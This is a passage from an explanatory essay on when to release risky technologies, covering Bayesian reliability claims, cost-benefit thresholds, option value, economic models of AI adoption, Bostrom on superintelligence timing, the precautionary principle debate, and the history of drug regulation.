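Staged use also depends on operators fixing the problems it reveals. Benjamin and colleagues found that the risk of losing a launch vehicle typically halved over the first 40 or so flights, as its operators removed each hidden fault they discovered. But Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk barely fell over its first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of danger. The risk fell in steps, mostly after accidents.

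### Counting what an expert believes

All these substitutes leave someone with a degree of confidence, which is hard to combine with test results without exaggerating either. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from an expert who can make a claim about a system but is not certain of it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs the expert can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

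Suppose an expert is 90% confident that a system fails in no more than one use in 100,000, and has no opinion about how bad it might be otherwise. Before any testing, the worst case is a 10% chance that the system always fails, so the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as about 10%. 1,000 uses without a failure rule out a system that always fails. The worst remaining case is a 10% starting chance that the system fails about once in 1,000 uses, since such a system could plausibly get through 1,000 uses without failing. By Bayes' rule, the chance of failure on the next use is then at most about 1 in 20,000.

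An observer with no prior opinion would put it at about 1 in 1,000 after the same test, so the expert's confidence makes a large difference. If the expert had been only 50% confident, the worst-case figure would be about 1 in 3,500. Comparing these figures shows how much of the conclusion comes from the test and how much from the expert, but the method provides no way to check whether the expert's confidence is justified. A NASA manager who was 90% sure of the 1 in 100,000 estimate could have put that belief into the formula and got a very reassuring answer.

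### When the use or the system changes

A system's failure rate depends on the setting in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Waymo would learn very little about driving in snow from another 200 million miles in Phoenix.

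Changes to the system cause the same difficulty, even when the old record is excellent. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the shuttle's fuel tank. Far more debris began to hit the shuttle, and Benjamin and colleagues report that the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. NASA had flown the shuttle more than 80 times by then, but with foam applied by a different process.

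Engineers can keep old evidence relevant by changing little at a time and keeping the parts of a system separate, so that a change in one is unlikely to affect the others. They still have to justify the claim that nothing important has changed. Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software and hardware. Waymo evaluates each new version before release, and the crash record is good evidence that this process has worked so far. The record is weaker evidence about the version now on the road, and weaker still about the next one.

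## When do the costs of error favour waiting, and when do they favour use?

Engineers who estimate a 5% chance of a serious fault must still decide whether that is low enough to use the technology. That depends on how much harm would come from using an unsafe technology and how much from withholding a safe one. If people are willing to measure both harms in the same unit, such as lives or money, simple arithmetic gives a rough answer.

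### A threshold from two costs

Let B be the benefit of a new technology if it is safe, compared with carrying on without it. Let H be the harm if it is unsafe, and p the chance that it is unsafe. On average, using the technology is worth

(1 − p) × B − p × H

Never using it is worth zero, so use is the better choice when this sum is positive, which means

p < B ÷ (B + H)

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the technology is worth using as long as the chance that it is unsafe is below 50%. If the harm would be 49 times as large as the benefit, the chance has to be below 2%. The two aviation authorities in the fuel-valve example used these thresholds. They could agree about every test result and disagree only about how much worse a crash is than years of leaks.

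Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, made a similar point about science in general. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists were that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that sure enough to set it off. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

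One objection is that scientists can avoid the value judgment by reporting a probability and letting someone else decide. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a 5% probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. This answer is rather weak, since a scientist can also report a range and the assumptions behind it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the criticism of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise on policy. In any case, an engineer who certifies a valve as "safe" has chosen a threshold, even if nobody wrote it down. If the engineer instead reports the estimated chance of a flaw, the people who would bear the consequences can debate the threshold openly.

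The formula treats the certain loss of one life as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million lives, and many people reject this equivalence. It also requires estimates of p and H that may be impossible to make, which is one reason some people turn to the precautionary principle instead.

### What a year's wait is worth

The threshold compares using a technology with never using it, but people can usually wait and find out more. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 a year for ten years, after which something better replaces it. If it is unsafe, it does 1,000 of harm and brings no benefit. The chance that it is unsafe is 5%, well below the threshold of 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. Using it now is worth

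0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

Now suppose that a perfect test will be ready in a year. Waiting for it costs a year's benefit but avoids all the harm:

0.95 × 90 = 85.5

Waiting is worth nearly twice as much as using the technology now, although use now easily met the earlier threshold. Someone who waits gives up only one year of benefit, so 10 replaces 100 in the formula and the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. Because 5% is above this new threshold, it is better to wait a year before using the technology.

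| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never use it | 0 |
| Use it now | 45 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test | 85.5 |
| Wait a year for a test that finds 60% of dangerous faults | 65.5 |
| Wait a year for a test that finds none | 35.5 |
| Use it now, if early harm costs only 50 and use can then stop | 92.5 |

A weaker test makes waiting less attractive. If the test finds 60% of dangerous faults, there is still a 2% chance that the technology is dangerous and passes, which lowers the value of waiting by 20. The test has to find at least 19% of dangerous faults to be worth a year's delay. False alarms also make waiting less attractive. If a test caught every dangerous technology but rejected half of the safe ones, waiting would be worth about 43, slightly less than using the technology now.

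The answer reverses in the last row of the table, where harm becomes apparent early, causes a loss of only 50 and stops when use stops. Use now is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5, which is more than waiting a year for even a perfect test. But this assumes that people will notice the harm and stop. If failing to do so would bring the full loss of 1,000, they need to be about 85% sure of stopping in time before use now beats waiting for the perfect test. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash, but did so only after the second.

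### Irreversibility and option value

In the example, the chance to wait for a perfect test raises the value of the best choice from 45 to 85.5. The difference, 40.5, is the option value, meaning the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this idea to the natural environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and concluded that an efficient policy generally restricts the damaging activity to some extent.

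The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* illustrates option value with a forest, in an example adapted here. The owner can clear the forest for farming now, which is worth 200 in total. Preserving it permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something very valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it does not. If both outcomes are equally likely, preservation is worth 190 on average, so a simple comparison favours clearing. But an owner who waits can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and otherwise clear it late, which is worth 140 in total. Waiting is therefore worth 230 on average. The option value is the gain over clearing now, which is 30.

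The calculation uses plain averages and assumes no aversion to risk. Waiting wins because it lets the owner make a better-informed choice later. Option value disappears if the owner can learn nothing more, or would make the same choice whatever they learned. It also shrinks if waiting itself does permanent damage. In the OECD's example of global warming, governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they cannot recover, but they allow warming they cannot reverse.

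Few people have measured option value in practice. The OECD describes one study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but made much less difference than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A decision maker with a poor estimate of H should probably improve that estimate before refining the theory.

### Can people learn about the harm without using the technology?

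*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"). After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage there continues. It is best for a sector to switch once the immediate gain outweighs the expected loss, which depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be stuck, and how much damage would follow.

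Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. In one illustration, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if it does happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 it falls to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

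In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster, but only if the damage it could do would be larger than its output. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement increases the potential harm from being stuck with it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more important, so a few years' delay matters less. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth favours earlier adoption. They chose the numbers for illustration and warn that the true values are hugely uncertain, so the 40 and 60 years are not forecasts.

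The model also assumes that people learn about the danger over time, however little they use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and questions it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but does damage of 100 per period if it is harmful, and that the only way to find out is to use it fully in the first period. If the chance of harm is 15%, the first period has an expected value of 10 − 15 = −5. People continue into the second period only if no harm has appeared, so its expected value is 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. Use is worth starting because the expected gain in the second period exceeds the expected loss in the first. It is worth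 starting whenever the chance of harm is below about 18%, compared with 10% if people learned nothing from the first period.

This works because people can stop using the technology. Gans also considered use that they cannot reverse, and compared how fast society should adopt a technology when it can learn with how fast it should when it cannot. Here, an optimist would use the technology on current evidence and a pessimist would not.

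| How people learn about harm | If use can be reversed | If use cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, while pessimists may try some use to learn |
| In the laboratory, or as time passes | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversible harm is a reason for caution. They disagree about whether people can learn about the harm without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they can. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but accept that early use might teach people more. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when conditions in the laboratory resemble those outside it, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as with students who use AI for their homework.

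Some faults can be found in tests, while others appear only in use. A bench test was enough to show that cold O-rings regained their shape slowly, but the weakness of the first Artemis heat shield appeared only in flight. It is therefore sensible to ask whether a test could reveal each feared harm, rather than to judge the technology as a whole.

If the danger would appear only in use, a small trial may be enough. In a press article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended small-scale experiments over a pause in AI development. If no laboratory test exists for the earlier example, a technology with a 5% chance of doing 1,000 of harm, a one-year trial at a tenth of full scale is worth about 81, compared with 45 for full use at once. This assumes that the trial would reveal any danger and limit the harm to 100. If even the small trial could do the full 1,000 of harm, its value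 falls to about 36. A small trial may also miss the danger. In Gans's model, a trial at a tenth of full scale has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the harm.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a regulator decide case by case whether to release an AI system immediately or require a controlled experiment first. After an experiment, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

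### What delay costs

If a technology saves lives, people die while others wait for evidence, and their deaths are as irreversible as deaths in a crash. Waiting does the most harm when most of the benefit comes early. Suppose a vaccine would bring 100 units of benefit, 60 of them in the first year of an epidemic. With the same 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, using the vaccine now is still worth 45, while waiting a year for a perfect test is worth 0.95 × 40 = 38. Critics of slow drug approval make this kind of argument.

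The philosopher Nick Bostrom has applied the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it might kill everyone, the launch still raises average life expectancy as long as

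(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever the chance of killing everyone is below 97%, which comes from the same threshold, B ÷ (B + H), with a benefit of 1,360 years of life and a harm of 40 years.

The 97%, like the 9% in the earlier example, comes from comparing use now with never. Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances, so waiting is better for as long as the yearly fall in risk outweighs the yearly deaths. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, his basic formula puts the best time to launch at about nine years, when the risk is about 19%. If it starts at 5% and falls at the same rate, the best time is immediately.

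Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then study that system directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly until that point and being ready to pause for months or a few years before full release. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) argues that postponing a pause in this way is worthwhile only if stronger models make safety research more productive and the results of earlier research would have lost much of their value. Even then, postponing may be a mistake, because people face the earlier dangers with less protection. Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries or becoming a permanent ban.

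The 97% threshold depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born, as Bostrom acknowledges. Someone who valued the loss of all future generations at 100 times the benefit to people alive today would get a threshold of about 1%. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to this omission and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss whether such consent is needed.

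Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His argument that waiting harms people is sound, and it applies to any technology that could save lives. His percentages deserve much less weight, because they depend on assumptions about lifespans and safety research that nobody can yet check.

### When the harm falls on other people

All these calculations assume that the decision-maker counts every benefit and harm, but a company usually has reason to count only its own share. Suppose the maker of the technology in the worked example would earn 30 of the 100 in benefits and pay only 20 of the 1,000 in harm before going bankrupt. Its threshold would be 30 ÷ (30 + 20), or 60%, compared with about 9% for society.

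The company also has less reason to wait. It does better by going ahead, because using the technology now is worth 27.5 to it and waiting a year for the perfect test is worth about 25.7. Society loses 40.5 from that decision. This can happen even when the company and the public agree that the chance of danger is 5% and nobody lies or misreads the evidence.

A maker's standard can also be too high. A maker that earned a tenth of the benefit but had to pay for all the harm would have a threshold of about 1%, and would hold back technologies that society ought to use. Gans cites a study in which patenting of implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of the makers' legal liability. A maker's standard is too low only when the maker bears a smaller share of the harm than it receives of the benefit. That is likely with disasters, since a company cannot pay out more than it has.

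Acemoglu and Lensman find the same effect across their model economy. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the new technology too early, and sectors sometimes adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax on the technology would slow adoption in every sector without correcting the order. A regulator could correct the order by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen, if it knew roughly which sectors those were.

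Makers may accept too much risk even when a disaster would kill them too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles on artificial general intelligence than humanity should. Bostrom's first calculation helps explain this. Someone who cared only about their own remaining years could accept a very high chance of death for a chance of centuries of life, and would give no weight to anyone born later.

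Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, looked for a rule that a regulator could use when a developer has such incentives and may also know more than the regulator. In their model, people can learn both through use and by waiting, and no one can reverse an expansion. Of the rules they consider, the one with the best guaranteed result for society, whatever the developer privately knows, is a limit on how far the developer may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A developer that stands to gain more than society from expanding, or to suffer less from the harm, will stay below the limit only if it sees a good reason to wait, and society then benefits from its caution. However, the regulator sets the limit using only its own information, so a developer that withholds bad test results may be allowed to expand too fast.

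## Is either default a sound rule for every new technology?

Cost-benefit analysis requires estimates, and good ones may not exist for a new technology. Governments then often turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm.

### A weak principle and a strong one

The weak form of the precautionary principle is fairly uncontroversial. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, 172 countries adopted a declaration that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The Rio Declaration doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone, so a country can follow it and still allow new technologies by default.

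The Wingspread Statement, which a group of physicians, scholars and environmentalists adopted in 1998, goes much further. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Unlike the Rio Declaration, it does not require the threat to be serious. It puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Neither document sets a standard of proof, so a manufacturer cannot tell from the Wingspread Statement how much it must prove.

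### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form of the principle but argues that the strong form gives no guidance. He calls it "literally paralyzing" because it forbids every course, including doing nothing. If every plausible risk calls for strict regulation, the regulation itself will often break that rule, because refusing a technology carries risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A country that bans genetically modified crops may miss out on cheaper and healthier food.

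One of Sunstein's examples is a plan to lower the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would cost more than $200 million a year and save between five and 112 lives. The lower limit could leave some people with worse water, even though it looks like the cautious choice. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even worse water.

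Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people look at one of the risks and overlook the others. For example, they feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain, and they tend to assume that nature is harmless.

### A presumption that makers can rebut

The legal scholar Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein attacked a caricature. In Sachs's version, the law should presume that an activity needs regulation if it poses a serious threat, even when scientists do not fully understand it. The maker can overcome this presumption by showing that the risk is acceptable. Legislators decide what "acceptable" means and could, for instance, require that the benefits exceed the harms. Until the maker shows this, the restriction could be a warning label or a limit on where people use the product, and need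 not be a ban.

The charge that Sunstein caricatured the precautionary principle is partly unfair, since he required a risk to be scientifically plausible before the principle applied. But he set that requirement very low, and Sachs's version is easier to defend.

Sachs's best example is the licensing of doctors. Every American state forbids people to practise medicine until they have proved that they are qualified. Legislators chose this rule without difficulty, even though it carries its own risk by limiting the supply of doctors. By the government's count at the time, 65 million Americans lived in areas with too few health professionals. A rule can also allow for the risks that its restrictions create. For example, the international treaty that bans the pesticide DDT lets countries register to keep using it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria.

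These examples show that strong precaution can work once somebody has decided where to apply it, but not that anyone can use the principle to make that decision. Legislators presumably license doctors because they think untrained surgeons would do more harm than a shortage of trained ones, which is the kind of comparison Sunstein wanted. Sachs himself would not apply the principle everywhere. Natural disasters have no proponent who could bear the burden of proof, and courts and insurers already deal reasonably well with chainsaws and skydiving. He would keep the principle for serious threats where later remedies are likely to fail, for instance because the victims never agreed to the risk or the maker could not afford to compensate them.

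### The same test for the precaution

In reply to the arsenic example, Sachs also doubts that anyone could work out how many households would switch to wells or how ill they would become, and he warns that opponents can use such side effects as a scare tactic. Many claims about new technologies are speculative in the same way, and speculation is no better a reason to reject a ban than to impose one.

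The philosopher Daniel Steel turned this idea into a test in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a usable version of the precautionary principle must specify how much evidence of what harm justifies which precaution. The precaution must also be proportionate, which means that the version of the principle that recommends it must not also recommend against it, and that people should choose the least costly precaution that meets this condition.

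A rule that bans anything that could conceivably cause serious harm is inconsistent, because it would forbid both using nuclear power and giving it up. If the rule required scientific evidence of the harm, it still could not consistently support a ban on nuclear power in a country that would burn coal instead, because there is plenty of evidence that coal smoke kills. It could probably support adding a second cooling system to each reactor and delaying Challenger's launch by a few hours, as Thiokol's engineers first suggested.

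Steel's test answers the charge of paralysis when the evidence for one danger is much stronger than the evidence for the other. It is less useful when there is good evidence for both dangers, as with a drug that cures many patients and kills a few. People then have to compare the two harms.

### Learning by trial and error

Supporters of release by default point out that people learn much of what they know about safety by using things. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticised the demand for "trial without error", which forbids trying anything without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Such a rule prevents small mistakes, but it also stops people from learning from them and leaves older dangers in place. Wildavsky thought that societies cannot foresee most dangers and should rely mainly on resilience, the ability to recover from surprises.

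Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, calls his version of this default "permissionless innovation". In a 2014 book of that name, he argued that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they would do serious harm. This default is also a rebuttable presumption, so Thierer and Sachs disagree mainly about who has the burden of proof.

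Their opponents could answer that makers should study a technology fully before releasing it. Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation*, a text from the 1970s, argues that this is often "not feasible", since people who look for a technology's indirect effects frequently get even the direct ones wrong. It also says aspirin probably would not pass a modern drug review, because it can cause stomach bleeding. Officials in 1890 would never have approved cars if they had correctly predicted that cars would kill more than 50,000 Americans a year. Yet most Americans evidently preferred to accept those deaths rather than drive at 15 or 20 miles per hour.

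Aspirin and the car are both success stories, however. Sachs cites a 2001 European Environment Agency study of cases that turned out badly, such as asbestos, which governments failed to restrict until long after its dangers were widely known. A correct forecast about cars in 1890 could also have led to safer roads and cars instead of a ban. Strict review does not stop all progress, since drug companies have kept developing antibiotics while having to prove them safe.

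The Hudson Institute argues that comfortable people tend to worry more about the harm a new technology might do than about the benefits they would miss without it. Much of the world is poor and may be willing to take larger risks to become richer. A single default for every country would ignore this difference.

### When there is no second trial

Trial and error works only if someone survives to learn from the error. Suppose a society tries 100 technologies, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the society can recover from each disaster, it will probably suffer one or two and learn from them. If a single disaster would end the society, its chance of surviving all 100 trials is about 37%.

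The Hudson Institute's text supports innovation but still recognises this difference. It compares killing everyone in the next generation with killing 0.1% of each of the next 1,000 generations. The number of deaths is the same, but only the first ends history. The text also argues that people need not worry much about small risks adding up over centuries, because later technology will probably provide cures. That hope is reasonable for slow pollution but not for a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to develop a cure.

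So release by default is unsound for harms of this kind, but that doesn't mean people should withhold everything that might conceivably cause one. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* warns that avoiding the worst case can itself create large or unknown risks, or lose enormous benefits. If an AI system might cause a catastrophe but might also prevent a deadly pandemic, both using it and withholding it have a terrible worst case.

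It is often better to preserve the ability to stop. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The short delays and reversible trials discussed earlier can provide that option. Both require looking for the harm in question, but not assessing every effect of a technology in advance.

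### Who has the information?

One reason to give makers the burden of proof is that they have better access to the facts. Sachs adds that a company that must prove its product safe has a reason to do research, but if the government must prove the product dangerous, the company may be better off not doing any, because bad results could lead to a ban. Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, calls this "strategic ignorance". The threat of lawsuits can discourage research further, since injured customers could use the company's own findings against it.

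This is a strong reason to make companies test their products and hand over the results. But if a company could still sell its product when the evidence was inconclusive, it would profit from weak tests, which are the most likely to be inconclusive. To make good testing worthwhile, the law also has to block the sale when the company's evidence falls short.

The argument is weaker when the maker cannot find the answer either. Sachs accepts that even extensive testing may not show what some chemicals do at very low doses. The case for putting the burden of proof on the maker then depends more on fairness, because the maker profits while other people bear much of the risk. But customers may also benefit, and a company that expects little profit from a valuable medicine may abandon it if the tests cost too much.

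Putting the burden of proof on makers also gives them a reason to slant the evidence, so a capable outsider has to check it. Sachs admits that such reviews can be expensive and may reduce competition. They make most sense where the possible harm is large and the maker could realistically find out about it.

### Does deep uncertainty favour going ahead?

In 2023 two well-known bloggers disagreed about what to do when nobody can predict a technology's effects. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) pointed out that nobody foresaw the consequences of the printing press, which included the scientific revolution and the writings of Hitler, yet hardly anyone would undo it. He thought people who expected AI to destroy humanity were claiming to foresee what nobody can. He argued that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways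 a society might adapt, so people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future. He recommended "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as unlikely, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had inferred "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he argued, nobody would know what to expect, but few would conclude that they were safe.

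In one of three attempts to rescue Cowen's argument, Alexander considered the argument that inventions rarely kill everyone. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has done so. But by his rough count, a more intelligent species of early human has arisen about a dozen times and wiped out its predecessor each time. The risk therefore looks like almost 0% or almost 100%, depending on the comparison.

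Alternatively, counting extinction as one of a hundred possible futures would give it a chance of about 1%, but anyone could lower that figure by thinking of more futures.

Finally, Cowen might be treating a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

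Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. However, his rule that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% chance has the same flaw as counting futures. It gives a hidden ball a 50% chance each of being red, blue and green, and these add up to 150%. Alexander reached his estimate of a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction by thinking about the question, not by applying this rule.

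Cowen's agnosticism also counts against his own conclusion. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is the kind of long-term forecast he says nobody can make. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* adds that engineers can often foresee a technical failure without foreseeing how a technology will change society. For example, they can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will affect politics.

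Deep uncertainty by itself favours neither default. Suppose people can agree only that the chance of a disaster is between 1% and 30%. If the consequences of error make the technology worth using whenever that chance is below 50%, they should use it, and if the threshold is 0.5%, they should not. Neither decision requires a better estimate. If the threshold is 10%, they cannot decide from the range alone, and they should ask whether they could learn more by waiting, as in the earlier example of the perfect test, and whether they could undo the harm.

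### Estimates instead of burdens

The coronavirus example also supports an objection to talking about the burden of proof at all. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reproduces an episode description which says that people who fear AI need to make "a more convincing case". They can reply that developers need to make a more convincing case for safety. Both sides may then argue for years about who has the burden of proof without anyone estimating the risk.

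The objection is right about what people should believe. A regulator that lacks proof of danger has not found a product safe, just as a court that acquits someone for lack of evidence has not found that person innocent. In principle, anyone with an estimate of the risk and a threshold for acceptable risk could decide without a burden of proof.

Someone still has to pay for the evidence, and some rule has to apply until it arrives. The people who make the estimate may have a stake in it, so it helps to require whoever bears the burden of proof to publish the estimate and its assumptions, so that others can challenge them. But people can also use a demand for numbers to dismiss a sound warning, such as Boisjoly's about the cold O-rings.

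### If a rival will go ahead anyway

Alexander's reply leaves out what may be Cowen's best argument. Cowen thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending whatever anyone decides about AI, so refusing AI would not prolong that period. He expects China to shape the technology if America waits, and he sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation.

Whether this justifies release depends on what the rival would do. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has an 8% chance. Leaving aside the benefits, the possible results are:

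| What happens | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Only the careful developer releases | 5% |
| Only the rival releases | 8% |
| Both release, and the dangers are independent | 12.6% |
| A rule holds both back | 0% while it lasts |

If an early release would make the rival give up, the careful developer reduces the risk by going first. If the rival would release its system anyway, a second system only adds to the danger, so waiting is better. Waiting may also help if the rival is hurrying because it fears losing. Even where going first would stop the rival, waiting is safer if it leaves less than a 62.5% chance that the rival releases, because 62.5% of the rival's 8% risk equals the careful developer's 5%.

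A developer that relies on this argument is therefore making a factual claim about someone else's plans, and it stands to gain if people believe the claim, so it should have to provide evidence. Even if the claim is true, it shows only that the developer's system may be less dangerous than the alternative, not that it is safe.

The argument is much weaker against a rule that binds everyone. If two developers each release a system because they expect the other to do so, both systems come out, even if both developers would have preferred that neither did. This is a reason for a common rule, which could require the same evidence from everyone or, as in calls to prohibit superintelligence, forbid the technology altogether.

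Such a rule has to constrain developers in practice. A national law can stop domestic rivals from using each other as an excuse for not following it, but the country still has to decide how to respond to foreign developers. The DDT treaty shows that governments can sometimes agree to restrict a useful technology. But no country expected DDT to give it military superiority, so an agreement on AI would probably need much stronger checks on compliance.

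## What happened where the law put the burden on makers, and where it did not?

Since 1938, American law has required drug companies to prove that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. From 1976 to 2016, it required the government to prove that an industrial chemical was dangerous before restricting it. Other countries and industries have assigned the burden of proof differently, and some have tried both approaches on the same product.

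### Drugs and thalidomide

In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. No federal law had required its maker to test it for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to prove to the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it, a rule known as pre-market approval. By the FDA's account, however, an application succeeded automatically if the agency did not act within 60 days, a limit it could extend to 180.

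This law kept off the American market thalidomide, a sedative that many doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until late 1961. It caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 children. Britain, where thousands of women took it, had no official safety review of drugs before sale until 1963. In the United States, an FDA medical officer named Frances Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the review period. She was still asking for data when the reports of deformed babies arrived from Europe. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases, mainly from samples the company had given to doctors as an experiment.

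The burden of proof clearly helped, since thalidomide reached patients in one country and not in the other. But Canada also required companies to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug. Its officials accepted the evidence for thalidomide, and more than 100 Canadian children were born with deformities. The American law worked because the official who judged the evidence was hard to satisfy.

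*Orphans in the Market* recounts that Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted to lower drug prices but found too little support for his bill until the thalidomide disaster revived it. The resulting 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, ended automatic approval, and gave the FDA control over trials in humans. The agency also had to assess the effectiveness of every drug introduced since 1938, according to *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's history. The rules on trials addressed a weakness that thalidomide had exposed, but requiring proof that a drug works would have done little to stop thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

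### What the stricter drug law cost

Peltzman, an economist, asked in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) whether patients had gained from the 1962 law. American companies introduced about 41 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a model to the years before the law, using the size of the market and the number of drugs already available to predict the number of new drugs. The model predicted that without the law, companies would have introduced 41 a year from 1963 to 1970, and he attributed the whole difference of 25 a year to the law.

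That loss would not matter if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling buyers, sales of new drugs before 1962 should have dropped once doctors had some experience of them, but they did not drop much. He estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition. Against this, he estimated that the law saved them well under $100 million a year in wasted spending. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all American spending on drugs.

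One of Peltzman's own checks points the other way. He went through the American Medical Association's published evaluations and counted drugs that were unproven, or no better than something cheaper. They made up 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62, but only nine of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman discounted this, partly because chance would produce such a pattern about 7% of the time, and partly because the money wasted was small beside the benefits of the good drugs. Still, the share fell by about half, as one would expect if the law had screened out some of the bad ones.

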